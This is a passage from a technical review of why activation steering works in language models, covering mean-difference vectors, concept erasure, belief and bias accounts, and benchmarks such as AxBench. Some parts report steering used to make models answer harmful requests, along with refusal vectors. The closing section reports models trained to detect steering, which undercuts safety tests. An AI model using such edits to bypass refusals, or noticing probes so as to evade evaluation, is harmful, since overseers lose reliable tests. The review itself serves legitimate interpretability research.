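The last-layer formula is roughly right for a vector added at an earlier layer only if the nonlinear part is small. The residual stream gives an added vector a direct path to the output from any layer. Yet when Panickssery's team added the same vector at different layers, its effect dropped steeply around layer 17 of 32. The direct path must therefore have contributed little, and most of the effect came from the nonlinear layers that the formula omits.

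The last-layer formula also helps explain why steering works poorly at that layer. A vector added there at every position raises the scores of the same words by the same amount each time, which cannot help the model plan a sentence. This is consistent with Subramani and colleagues' optimised vectors, which failed when added just before GPT-2's output.

### What makes the mean difference special

Other results concern which direction is best given two groups of activations, without considering the model's later layers. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, June 2023) proved that no linear classifier can detect a concept better than guessing if and only if the average activation is the same with and without the concept. The proof that equal averages are enough is simple. A linear classifier's average score for a group is its score for the group's average activation, so if two groups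 have the same average activation, they get the same average score, and the activations don't help the classifier tell them apart.

To hide a concept from linear classifiers, one therefore has to remove the difference in means. Belrose and colleagues also found the edit that does this with the smallest average squared change. For a concept with two values, their formula simplifies to

h′ = h − [ w·(h − μ) / (w·δ) ] δ

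Here δ is the difference in means, μ is the overall average, and w is δ corrected for how much the activations vary in each direction. This correction gives w the same direction as a standard linear classifier. The formula uses w to measure how much of the concept is present and δ to remove it. This is another way to understand why Li's team found that the best direction for reading truth from an attention head was not the best one for steering.

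Directional ablation uses δ for both purposes. It also makes the averages equal, but usually changes the activations more than necessary. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two edits agree when the activations average to zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. Real activations have a large common offset, so they don't meet this condition without preprocessing.

In October 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark showed that mean differences steer well. The research group EleutherAI later offered a theoretical explanation of why adding them works. It assumes that the model computes the concept with some linear formula β·h, where h is the activation and β is unknown but does better than guessing on the researcher's examples. Any such β must have a positive dot product with the mean difference δ, so adding δ always increases β·h, as intended. No other direction has this guarantee.

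For example, suppose δ is (1, 0) and β is either (0.1, 5) or (0.1, −5). Adding δ changes the reading by 0.1 in both cases, while adding (0.8, 0.6) changes it by 3.08 in the first case and by −2.92 in the second. The mean difference is the safe choice, but its effect may be small, and someone who knew β would do better by adding β. The guarantee also assumes that the reading is linear. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that on three of four tasks, the standard vector steered the wrong way at most layers, which should not happen if that assumption holds.

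Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, gave a different justification in February 2024. They wrote that researchers already used the mean difference for steering but that "so far it lacks a theoretical justification". They asked for the smallest edit that gives toxic text, for instance, the same average activation as non-toxic text. The average squared size of an edit splits into two parts:

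(size of the average change)² + variance of the change

The requirement fixes the average change at the difference in means. The variance of the change is smallest, at zero, when every activation changes by the same amount, so the best edit is to add the difference in means to every toxic activation. EleutherAI derived a similar result at about the same time.

This proof even gives the coefficient, which is 1. But it assumes that matching the averages is enough and that the change to the activations should be small. It doesn't cover the text the model will write. It also applies only to activations from the unwanted group, so using it requires a way to recognise them, whereas most steering methods edit every input.

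Singh and colleagues went on to require that the two groups also have the same spread. With a single number, the best edit is then

h′ = target mean + (target spread / source spread) × (h − source mean)

If toxic activations average 0 with a spread of 2, and non-toxic ones average 5 with a spread of 1, an activation of 4 moves to 7. Adding the mean difference would move it to 9, which is four spreads above the non-toxic average. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) derives the same formula by finding the way to turn one bell-shaped cloud of activations into another with the least movement. The formula reduces to plain addition only when the clouds have the same shape.

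The extended edit, which matches the spread as well as the averages, often worked better. Singh and colleagues tested how accurately people's professions could be predicted from their biographies, and measured the gap in accuracy between men and women. With Llama 2, matching only the averages reduced the gap from 0.143 to 0.139, while the extended edit reduced it to 0.085. In a second task, matching the averages lowered the share of toxic completions from GPT-2 from 25% to 16%, and the extended edit lowered it to 9%, although the text became less fluent. In a third task, involving dialects, the two edits did about equally well. A theory of steering did lead to a new method in this case, but all these experiments edited the last layer, so they avoided the nonlinear computation that makes steering at middle layers hard to explain.

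### Steering as a change in belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with putting examples in the prompt. It first appeared in November 2025, two and a half years after activation addition. In this account, a model has degrees of belief in concepts, such as "I am answering as a psychopath". By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a concept equal its log-odds before any evidence (the prior) plus a term for the evidence. Examples in the prompt add evidence, while steering changes the prior.

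If a concept has a probability of 10%, its log-odds are log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. A vector that adds 2.2 brings them to 0, which is a probability of 50%. Adding 4.4 brings them to 2.2, which is 90%. If the concept starts at 1%, adding 2.2 raises its probability to only about 8%.

| Added to the log-odds | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 2.2 | 50% | 8% |
| 4.4 | 90% | 45% |
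| 6.6 | 99% | 88% |

As the coefficient increases, the probability of the behaviour follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Equal increases in the coefficient can therefore have unequal effects on behaviour.

The full formula for a prompt with N examples is

log-odds = b + aα + γN^p

where b is the original prior, a is the effect of each unit of steering, and γ and p describe how quickly examples add up. The power p is below 1 because earlier research had found that each further example adds less. Suppose b is −4.4, γ is 1.1 and p is 0.5. Without steering, the concept reaches 50% after 16 examples. If steering adds 2.2, it takes only four.

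The formula implies that the effects of steering and examples add up in log-odds. They would not if, for instance, steering made the model learn more from each example. Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. They gave the model up to 128 examples of a persona's answers to yes-or-no questions and steered it with a difference-in-means vector. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's answers at others. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.98 for the answers and 0.97 for the number of examples at which a persona became more likely than not.

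These predictions are good, and a safety researcher could use them to judge how close a model is to a sudden change. But the researchers fitted all four constants to each persona's data, so the formula did not predict how a new vector would behave. It also described averages over many questions better than individual answers. It held only over a limited range of strengths, roughly −3 to 3 for three of the personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Where steering did work, it usually worked at only one or a few layers, and the theory does not predict which.

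The derivation also assumes much of what needs explaining. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log-odds of a concept are a linear function of a middle layer's activation. Moving along the concept's direction then adds a constant to the log-odds, just as it does at the last layer. They acknowledge this gap, writing that it is "unclear precisely why activation steering methods work".

Calling the constant a change in the prior is partly an interpretation, because a vector that supplied the same amount of evidence with every prompt would produce the same formula. The experiments support the claim that the terms add, but cannot show that one term acts as a prior in the model and another as evidence.

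### Steering as a change to a layer's bias

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, compare steering with fine-tuning. Many steps inside a transformer multiply an activation by a matrix of weights W and add a fixed vector b, called the bias. Adding a steering vector to the result gives

Wh + (b + αv)

which is the same as changing the bias. Turner had already made this observation in 2024. Xu's team put it in a common framework with ordinary fine-tuning, which can change both W and b, and with LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that adds a simple matrix to W. A bias change is the same for every input, while the effect of a weight change depends on the activation. It also involves far fewer numbers. In a step that turns 4,000 numbers into 4,000 others, the bias has 4,000 entries and the matrix has 16 million.

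This equivalence is exact and needs no hypothesis about concepts, but it does not explain why a particular bias makes a model more cheerful. Xu and colleagues address this with a theory of what happens as the edit gets stronger. They separate a model's preference for a concept from its ability to do the task. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 to a positive restaurant review and 0.1 to a matching negative one, and steering changes these to 0.09 and 0.01. The ratio rises from 3 to 9, so the preference is stronger, but the total falls from 0.4 to 0.1 because the model now gives more probability to text that is neither review.

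They found the same pattern for steering, LoRA and weight changes. For small edits, the log-odds of the preference changed in a straight line, as in the belief account. For larger edits, the line bent and flattened, and the ability to do the task declined. Their explanation is that activations normally stay near a curved, low-dimensional region, or manifold, and that later layers cannot properly process activations far from it. They multiply the straight line by a decay factor D(α), which falls as the edit moves further from the region:

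preference log-odds = (kα + c) × D(α) + d

The fitted curves account for more than 95% of the variation in most settings and at least 83% in all of them. However, D has six adjustable constants, three for positive coefficients and three for negative ones, which brings the total for the preference curve to nine. A formula with nine constants can fit many smooth curves, so the good fit is only weak evidence that activations leave a manifold. The theory also does not specify the manifold's shape. The belief account used four constants and predicted results at strengths that the researchers had left out of the fit, which is a harder test.

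The framework did lead to a new training method, SPLIT, which rewards both preference and the ability to do the task. The results reveal a weakness in explanations based on the mean difference. On the psychopathy test, a mean-difference vector raised a Gemma model's score from 50% to only 53%. A vector trained with SPLIT raised it to 99%, close to the 100% from training the layer's weights. Changing the bias was evidently enough to control this behaviour, but the mean difference was a poor choice of bias. These results do not contradict the proofs by EleutherAI and Singh's team, because "best" in those proofs means having a guaranteed sign or changing the activations least, and neither implies a strong effect on behaviour.

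### How the effect depends on strength

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) study how the coefficient affects the probability of each token. To make the problem solvable, they use a toy model with one freely chosen vector for each text and no layers between it and the output. They assume that the model has learned its training data perfectly, that every concept is a set of tokens, and that each text contains only one concept. They concede that this is unrealistic, since abstract concepts rarely correspond to a neat list of words.

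In this toy model, adding a mean-difference vector multiplies the probability of each token z by

exp(αM(z))

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. M(z) measures how much more likely z is after texts with the concept than after texts without it. Suppose three words have M values of 2, 1 and 0, and starting probabilities of 1%, 9% and 90%.

| Coefficient α | Word with M = 2 | Word with M = 1 | Word with M = 0 |
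|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0% |

The middle word becomes more likely and then less likely, because it first takes probability from the word with M = 0 and then loses it to the word with M = 2. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of nearly all tokens rise and fall in this way, and that tokens of the target concept peak at higher strengths than the others. This suggests a useful range of strengths in which the concept is already common but a few words do not yet dominate the output. They also prove that the target concept's overall probability follows an S-shaped curve. Any small edit makes the model worse at predicting its training text, by an amount that grows with α², because a perfectly trained model cannot improve on that text.

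The team then turned to real transformers. If a vector enters at a middle layer, the final activation is

h + αv + R(α)

before the last rescaling, where R(α) stands for everything that later layers do in response to the edit. R(α) stays within a fixed range because each layer rescales its input. The earlier argument about rescaling and large coefficients in GPT-2 therefore extends to the model's final output, which no longer depends on the prompt once α is large enough.

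Experiments on eleven language models showed bumps, mostly S-shaped curves for the concept, and losses that grew with α² near zero and levelled off at large strengths. At very high strength, a vector for joy made words such as "happiness" and "ecstatic" the most likely. However, some predictions failed in the middle layers. In the toy model, the words with the largest M become the most likely at high strength. In real models this held at the last layer, but generally not at intermediate ones. For some vectors, punctuation marks became the most likely before words for the concept did.

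Taimeskhanov's team and Park and colleagues seem to disagree about how steering affects unrelated concepts, largely because they measure different things. Taimeskhanov's team predicts that steering can make these concepts less likely. In Park's theorem, the probability of choosing one word over the other within a pair, such as "King" or "king", stays constant. If steering makes "queen" much more likely, both of these words must become less likely, but the ratio between them can stay the same.

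This theory also does not give the right coefficient for a new vector. It suggests finding the strength at which the text breaks down, then searching below it for the best balance between expressing the concept and preserving text quality. That would shorten the usual coefficient sweep but not replace it.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a vector's success in steering a model cannot establish that the model itself uses that direction for the concept. For small edits, adding αv to an activation changes the output by roughly αJv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive the output is to each part of the activation. If a vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ steer equally well. For instance, if later layers ignore the second number in a two-number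 activation, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same effect, although they are 79 degrees apart.

The algebra is correct, but it requires directions that have no effect on later layers. The authors infer that such directions exist from research suggesting that J often has fewer effective dimensions than the activation. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may matter on another.

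In Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments on a Llama and a Qwen model, adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector changed the results by only about 0.12 or 0.13 standard deviations on average. Turner's team had already found that random vectors barely affect GPT-2, which makes this less surprising. Venkatesh and Kurapath also got similar results from mean differences and principal components, even though the two vectors often pointed in quite different directions. For sentiment in Llama, the directions were largely opposite, with a cosine of −0.54. If both vectors had strong effects along a single sentiment direction, they should have pushed the text in opposite ways. Two vectors that hardly steer at all would also give similar results, so this case is weak evidence that different vectors can have the same effect.

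Other studies give better evidence for the general point. Cheng and colleagues found that refusal vectors with low cosine similarity worked through almost the same connections in later layers, and Braun found that different types of prompt gave clearly different vectors that performed similarly overall. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) raises the same doubt about where a behaviour is located. It repeats the set-up of inference-time intervention with 16 attention heads. The best possible edit to these heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning the whole model did, yet the paper concludes that truthfulness was not located in them.

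### When the best path is curved

All the explanations so far treat steering as movement along a straight line. If a model arranges a concept in a curve, as some models seem to do with the days of the week, steering in a straight line moves the activation off the curve. For example, on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight path from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.71 from the centre. The model may never produce such an activation on ordinary text.

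In one example from *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model's predictions follow a bell curve, and the researchers wanted to move the average from 300 to 500 without changing the spread. Steering with a mean difference pointing towards 700 brought the average to 500 but made the spread too wide, while following the curve that the activations normally lie on kept it roughly right. *Curveball Steering* (2026) compared methods on artificial sets of activations with adjustable curvature, and a nonlinear method did better than addition when the curvature was high.

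*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares three ways to choose a path: a straight line, a path through activations that occur naturally, and a path that produces natural outputs. The last two roughly matched, which suggests that the shape of the activations mirrors the shape of the model's behaviour. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) treats addition as the special case in which the space is flat, and concludes that addition fails because researchers have used the wrong geometry, not because steering is broken.

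Curvature is a testable explanation for a vector's failure if researchers measure the curve first and then predict where a straight path will go wrong, as *The Shape of Beliefs* proposes. The explanation would be hard to refute if they only appealed to curvature after a vector had failed. Applying these theories also requires more information than the methods they are meant to replace, because a mean difference needs two groups of examples, whereas a curved path needs examples along its length.

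### Which explanations compete

Most of these accounts are compatible for small edits. The belief account, the bias-change account and the toy model of steering strength all imply that a concept's log-odds rise steadily with the coefficient, so an S-shaped probability curve supports all three about equally. Adding a small vector can also work when representations are curved, because a short enough piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight.

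The explanations differ more about large edits. Bigelow's formula implies that the concept's probability keeps approaching 100%. In practice it doesn't, so Bigelow's team restricts the formula to moderate strengths. Xu's team attributes the decline to activations leaving their normal region, while Taimeskhanov's team attributes the final plateau to rescaling. Both could be right, because a model might start to write badly long before the steering vector overwhelms the prompt. Taimeskhanov's explanation is easier to test because researchers can calculate the final word probabilities from the vector before steering the model, whereas under Xu's they have to steer it first to find where the decline begins.

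Park's theory is also more compatible than it seems with the argument that many vectors have the same effect. His directions are nearly unique at the last layer, where almost any change to the activation changes its dot products with the output vectors. Directions that don't affect the model's output are more plausible in earlier layers, which his theory does not cover.

The accounts disagree mainly about whether a concept has one direction that works throughout a middle layer. The belief account assumes it does, at least within a certain range, but according to the work on curved representations, this is false for some concepts. None of the accounts shows why training a deep network would produce such a direction, or why the later layers would respond to it in much the same way across thousands of different prompts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the effect of steering from training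 in a toy model, but they can do so only because the model has no middle layers.

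## 2024 to 2026: whether theory predicts failures and yields better methods

A theory that explained steering should predict when a vector will fail and lead to methods that work better than those found by trial and error. Larger tests published from 2024 onwards make it possible to check both.

### Averages that hide failures

Early papers mostly reported average effects, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each question in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 sets of two-option questions, using the smallest Llama 2 chat model and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. For each question, they steered the model with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how strongly it preferred the answer showing the target behaviour. They then fitted a line to preference against coefficient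 and called its slope "steerability". A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Every behaviour had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. For many of the behaviours that steered poorly, the vector shifted the preference in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions. An average can hide this, since a vector that raises the preference by 2 on 60% of questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest has an average effect of 0.8.

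Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised the answer letters, as Panickssery had recommended, but a vector could still work better for one letter. The vector for accepting correction worked better when B was the answer that matched the behaviour, and the one for a model's awareness of being a language model when it was A. The team found no pattern to which letter worked better.

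Under the exact formula for the last layer, adding a vector just before the answer changes the log-odds of A over B by the same amount for every question. If the matching answer is A in half of the questions and B in the other half, the vector helps with one half and moves the other half the wrong way. Steering can work on such questions only if later layers combine the vector with information from the question about each letter. Where almost half of the questions moved the wrong way, the vector may have mostly pushed the model towards one letter.

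Tan and colleagues also loosely expected each layer to hold a different level of abstraction, so that steering would work best at the layer whose level matched the behaviour. Turner's rule of thumb for GPT-2 was similar. But when Tan and colleagues tried every layer, the best one was much the same for most behaviours, and they used layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen throughout.

Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other. The vectors usually still worked when the team added instructions to the prompt, though less well, and they transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviours it does not already show. The team suggested that a behaviour may be hard to steer because the data are poor, because the model has no direction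 for it, or because the model represents it as several behaviours. The linear picture is compatible with all three explanations, and it had not predicted which behaviours would fail.

### Agreement and separation

Braun looked for warning signs in the activations themselves. He used 36 sets of questions and the same Llama model, and computed two measures from the 250 pairs behind each vector. Agreement is the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. Separation compares the two groups of activations along the line between their averages:

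d′ = gap between the averages / typical standard deviation

He then steered the model on 500 other questions for each behaviour. Both measures correlated significantly with the average effect and with the share of questions on which the vector backfired. That share was about a third overall and ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

Low agreement is more likely to mean that different questions need different directions, which a single vector cannot provide, than that the average is imprecise. For most behaviours, a vector computed from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500, so collecting more pairs would have changed little.

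Vector length may account for part of the correlation. The behaviours that steered best also had larger activation differences, so their vectors shifted activations more at the same coefficient. Length does not easily explain why these vectors also backfired less often.

Agreement between training pairs can help to rank behaviours by how easy they are to steer, but a further experiment by Braun makes it doubtful that agreement causes steering to succeed. When he added instructions or worked examples to the training prompts, the pairs agreed much more closely. With some kinds of prompt, a vector from only ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the full vector for most behaviours. Yet none of the seven kinds of prompt he compared produced vectors that steered clearly better than the others. The pairs may have agreed more just because they shared the added text.

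Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. They used half of each dataset to compute the vector and the measures, and the other half to test steering. Their best measure was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

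where |v| is the length of the difference in means. They compared it with agreement and with two measures of the activations' overall shape. Manifold capacity depends on how few random dimensions are enough to tell the two groups apart, and intrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions over which the differences spread. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with steerability.

| Measure | Range over six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
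|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Across all the models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which accounts for about 58% of the variation. Length is again a possible confounder, because the ratio contains the vector's squared length and steerability is the effect per unit of coefficient. But length is probably not the whole explanation, because agreement, which is based on angles, predicted steerability nearly as well.

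To find out what the ratio detects, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from one known direction plus a random selection of others. The ratio correlated strongly with how closely the difference in means matched the known direction (0.91), weakly with the number of other directions present (−0.33), and not at all with how much the directions overlapped (−0.01). This suggests that steering fails when the difference in means misses the right direction. But the artificial data always contained a right direction, so the experiment could not reveal cases where none exists.

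The linear picture implies that a vector should work better when the pairs agree, and the tests could have shown otherwise, so in that limited sense theory predicted a pattern of failure. The sizes of the correlations and the choice of the best measure came from the data. Both studies tested steering on new questions, but neither set a cut-off using some behaviours or models and then tried it on others. A researcher could use these measures to choose the more promising of two datasets, but neither study gives a value above which a vector will work. Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that their results are correlations and may have a common cause they did not measure.

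### Before or after the behaviour appears

Part of the failure may come from reading activations in the wrong place. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the edit the same and varied only the text and token positions used to compute the vector. They tried to make three models mention a topic such as coffee, adopt a style, refuse, or answer with readable nonsense. Another language model judged an output successful only if it showed the behaviour in normal, readable text. The table shows average success rates.

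| Text behind the vector | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer alone | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The answer alone did worst, although it shows the behaviour most plainly. Ye and colleagues concluded that an activation steers best when it comes from the point where the model is about to produce the behaviour. Their conclusion agrees with Panickssery's explanation of why activations at the answer letter had worked so well. Averages over answers can still work for a style, such as heavy emoji use, because a model writing in that style is always about to continue it.

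The explanation implies that activations taken after the answer should be much less useful in tasks that end with the answer. Once a model has given "small" as the opposite of "big", it has nothing left to continue. As expected, activations from just before the answer did far better on 16 such tasks in all three models. However, the texts with answers also differed in having no instruction or worked examples, and the team averaged over their tokens instead of using the last one.

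The success rates are the best Ye and colleagues found over a grid of layers and strengths, so they are somewhat optimistic. When the team chose the settings on some questions and tested them on others, the last token of the prompt still beat the average over answers.

The team also used its explanation to design a method called tail subtraction. The activation just before an answer reflects the behaviour as well as the question and the opening words of the reply. The team therefore ran the model on the question and opening words without the instruction and examples, and subtracted the resulting activation. This should help more if the question and opening words dominate the original activation. The next table shows how similar the activations were with and without the instruction and examples, and compares tail subtraction with an ordinary contrast when both use averages.

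| Model | Cosine similarity | Ordinary contrast | Tail subtraction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.584 | 0.725 | 0.141 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.77 | 0.601 | 0.863 | 0.262 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.348 | 0.546 | 0.198 |

Tail subtraction did best in every model. Qwen had the highest similarity but gained least, although Ye and colleagues write that Gemma and Qwen gained most, in line with their high similarities. When the vectors came from principal components instead of averages, all three models gained about the same, between 0.09 and 0.12. As with mean-centring, the argument led to a better method but did not predict where it would help most.

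### A theory of features against simple baselines

Sparse autoencoders have the most explicit theory of any steering tool. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Each concept has a direction that overlaps slightly with others, which works as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. A sparse autoencoder also uses only a few of its directions at a time, so it should recover the model's own concepts, and each direction should be a ready-made steering vector.

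*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a large scale. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, taken from the labels that a language model had given to directions in existing autoencoders. The supervised methods received 144 labelled examples per concept. The steered models then had to work the concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero.

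The table gives averages over the four layers. For detection, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
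| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means steered better than the autoencoders, and prompting beat both by a wide margin. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 came closest to fine-tuning. It learns one direction per concept, trained both to detect the concept and to make the labelled answers more likely. Its performance came from optimising for the task rather than from a new account of how models represent concepts.

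Theory did better at predicting how probes would compare with the difference in means. Probes were almost perfect detectors but poor steering vectors. The statistical arguments from 2023 had given a reason to expect this, because a classifier downweights noisy dimensions that the model may still use. Similarly, using labelled examples to pick a better autoencoder direction raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

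Tuning is unlikely to explain the ranking of the steering methods. For each concept and method, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions and tested the best strength on five others. The labels are a more serious problem because they came from an automatic process that tends to describe single words instead of broader ideas. The team acknowledges that poor labels account for some of the autoencoders' low score. On the other hand, the test used only concepts that the autoencoders supposedly contained.

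### Better autoencoders or easier tests?

Several groups replied that people had been using the wrong directions. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), published four months later, gives each direction an input score, for how well its associated words match the text that activates it, and an output score, for how well they match its effect on what the model writes. Directions with high output scores steered significantly better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant. This explains why a direction that detects a concept well can steer poorly, but researchers have to intervene on the model to find out which directions have the desired effect.

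*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected directions by how they changed the model's confidence in its next token. With the judge from AxBench, the average score for Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.133 to 0.328. The relative gain was smaller for the larger Gemma model. Part of such a gain can come from discarding directions that steer badly, which raises the average without improving any direction and doesn't help someone who wants to steer with one of the discarded concepts.

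*From Input to Output* (2026) therefore compares filters at different levels of coverage, the share of concepts they keep. Its filter combines evidence about what activates a direction with evidence about what the direction does. On 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, the area under this filter's curve of score against coverage was 30.5% larger than for the output-score filter and 23.2% larger than with no filter. These figures imply that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. The earlier distinction may be sound, but using it to select directions did not help in this comparison.

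The strongest reply was *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which relabelled autoencoder directions using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, whose users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". A direction that was active mainly in posts with a certain tag received that tag as its label. Steering Gemma-2-9B with these directions came close to the LoRA score from AxBench on several of the site's forums, but remained below prompting.

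The scores are not directly comparable. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so the concepts were probably easier. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength more thoroughly, testing 20 values with about 15 answers each, while AxBench tested 14 values with five answers each. They write that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all directions, but the AxBench paper describes choosing a separate strength for each concept.

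Better labels probably still account for much of the improvement. With the new labels, steering almost matched prompting on the score for including the concept, but with the old labels a large gap remained. Removing the output score from the selection made little difference. Autoencoders that used more directions at a time steered about as well as sparser ones, which fits poorly with the theory that sparsity separates one concept from another.

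### Deriving the edit from the data

Other methods start from the geometry or statistics of activations. Singh and colleagues still have the clearest controlled result for affine editing and optimal transport. Their spread-matching edit beat the plain shift on two of three tasks at the last layer. But they always used a coefficient of 1 for the plain shift, and searching over coefficients might have narrowed the gap.

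*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that text deteriorates when an edit pushes activations outside their normal range. The method takes activations from prompts that show the behaviour, reduces them to a few dimensions, and models the region that contains 95% of them. For each activation h, it uses the largest α that keeps h + αv inside this region.

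Suppose each activation is a single number, and activations with the behaviour have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so that 95% lie between about 3 and 7. If v is 5, an activation of 0 gets a coefficient of 1.4 and an activation of 4 gets 0.6, which moves both to 7. A fixed coefficient of 1 would move them to 5 and 9. When no coefficient reaches the region, the method uses the one that comes closest.

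The team compared this with two fixed coefficients and with MERA, an earlier method that also adapts the strength to the input. The table shows results averaged over six models. A correction score of 1 means that steering fixed every answer that lacked the desired behaviour, and lower perplexity means more natural text.

| Method | Correction, one-token answers | Correction, free text | Perplexity, free text |
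|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution steering | 0.38 | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| Fixed coefficient of 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| Fixed coefficient of 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |

In-distribution steering had the best correction scores, but tuning could account for much of its lead. Vogels and colleagues tried only two fixed coefficients and calibrated MERA on a single dataset of spam messages. In the smaller Gemma model, their method's average strength on free text was 1.5 to 4 times the fixed coefficient of 1. A simple method with a coefficient chosen for each behaviour might have done as well. When the aim was to make the models answer harmful requests in free text, the fixed coefficient of 1 corrected slightly more answers than the new method in three of the six models, with lower perplexity.

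The new method used the same settings everywhere, which is an advantage over a separate sweep for each behaviour, but its designers still had to choose those settings. They kept enough dimensions to capture 40% of the variance, which is within the 30 to 42% that worked best in their own tests on five datasets. They derived a formula for the coefficient from the idea of a normal range, but the size of that range and the choice of layers still depended on thresholds.

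Rotation, another alternative, turns an activation towards the desired direction without changing its length, whereas addition usually changes both. Vogels and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Hieu Vu and Tan Nguyen in which rotation could outperform addition. They point out that a rotated activation may still leave the normal range, and suggest combining the two ideas.

### Models that notice steering

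Researchers who use steering in safety tests assume that the model cannot detect it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) showed in *Steering Awareness* that a model can learn to do so. They fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it stood for. After training on 500 concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for new concepts, named the concept in 71.2% of cases, and raised no false alarms. Before training, it detected 7.9%. The weakest model, Llama 3 8B, detected only 43.3% after training.

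None of the main explanations of steering had addressed whether a model could report an edit. The immediate inspiration was another experiment, in which Jack Lindsey at Anthropic had added vectors to Claude models and found that they sometimes noticed. But the linear picture does provide a reason to expect that models could learn this. If activations normally vary in a bell-shaped way, the best detector is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, which a model can easily compute. In one dimension, how easy the edit is to detect depends on

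α × length of the vector / normal standard deviation

Fonseca Rivera and Africa predicted from the full version of this formula that detection would rise steeply once the coefficient passed a certain point, and that it would depend on the vector's direction as well as its size. If the vector were 1.5 standard deviations long, a detector with a 2.5% false-alarm rate would detect about 11% of edits at a coefficient of 0.5, 32% at 1 and 85% at 2. The trained Gemma model detected 0%, 56% and 94% at those coefficients.

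The steep rise is weak evidence for the formula, because almost any detector would improve roughly this way. The dependence on direction is more informative. Gemma usually detected vectors from other methods if they pointed in a similar direction to the difference in means used in training. It detected 91% of vectors from a logistic regression probe (cosine similarity 0.86), but only 1% of vectors from principal components (cosine similarity 0.29). Gemma also ignored most random vectors of the same size, but it was trained to do so.

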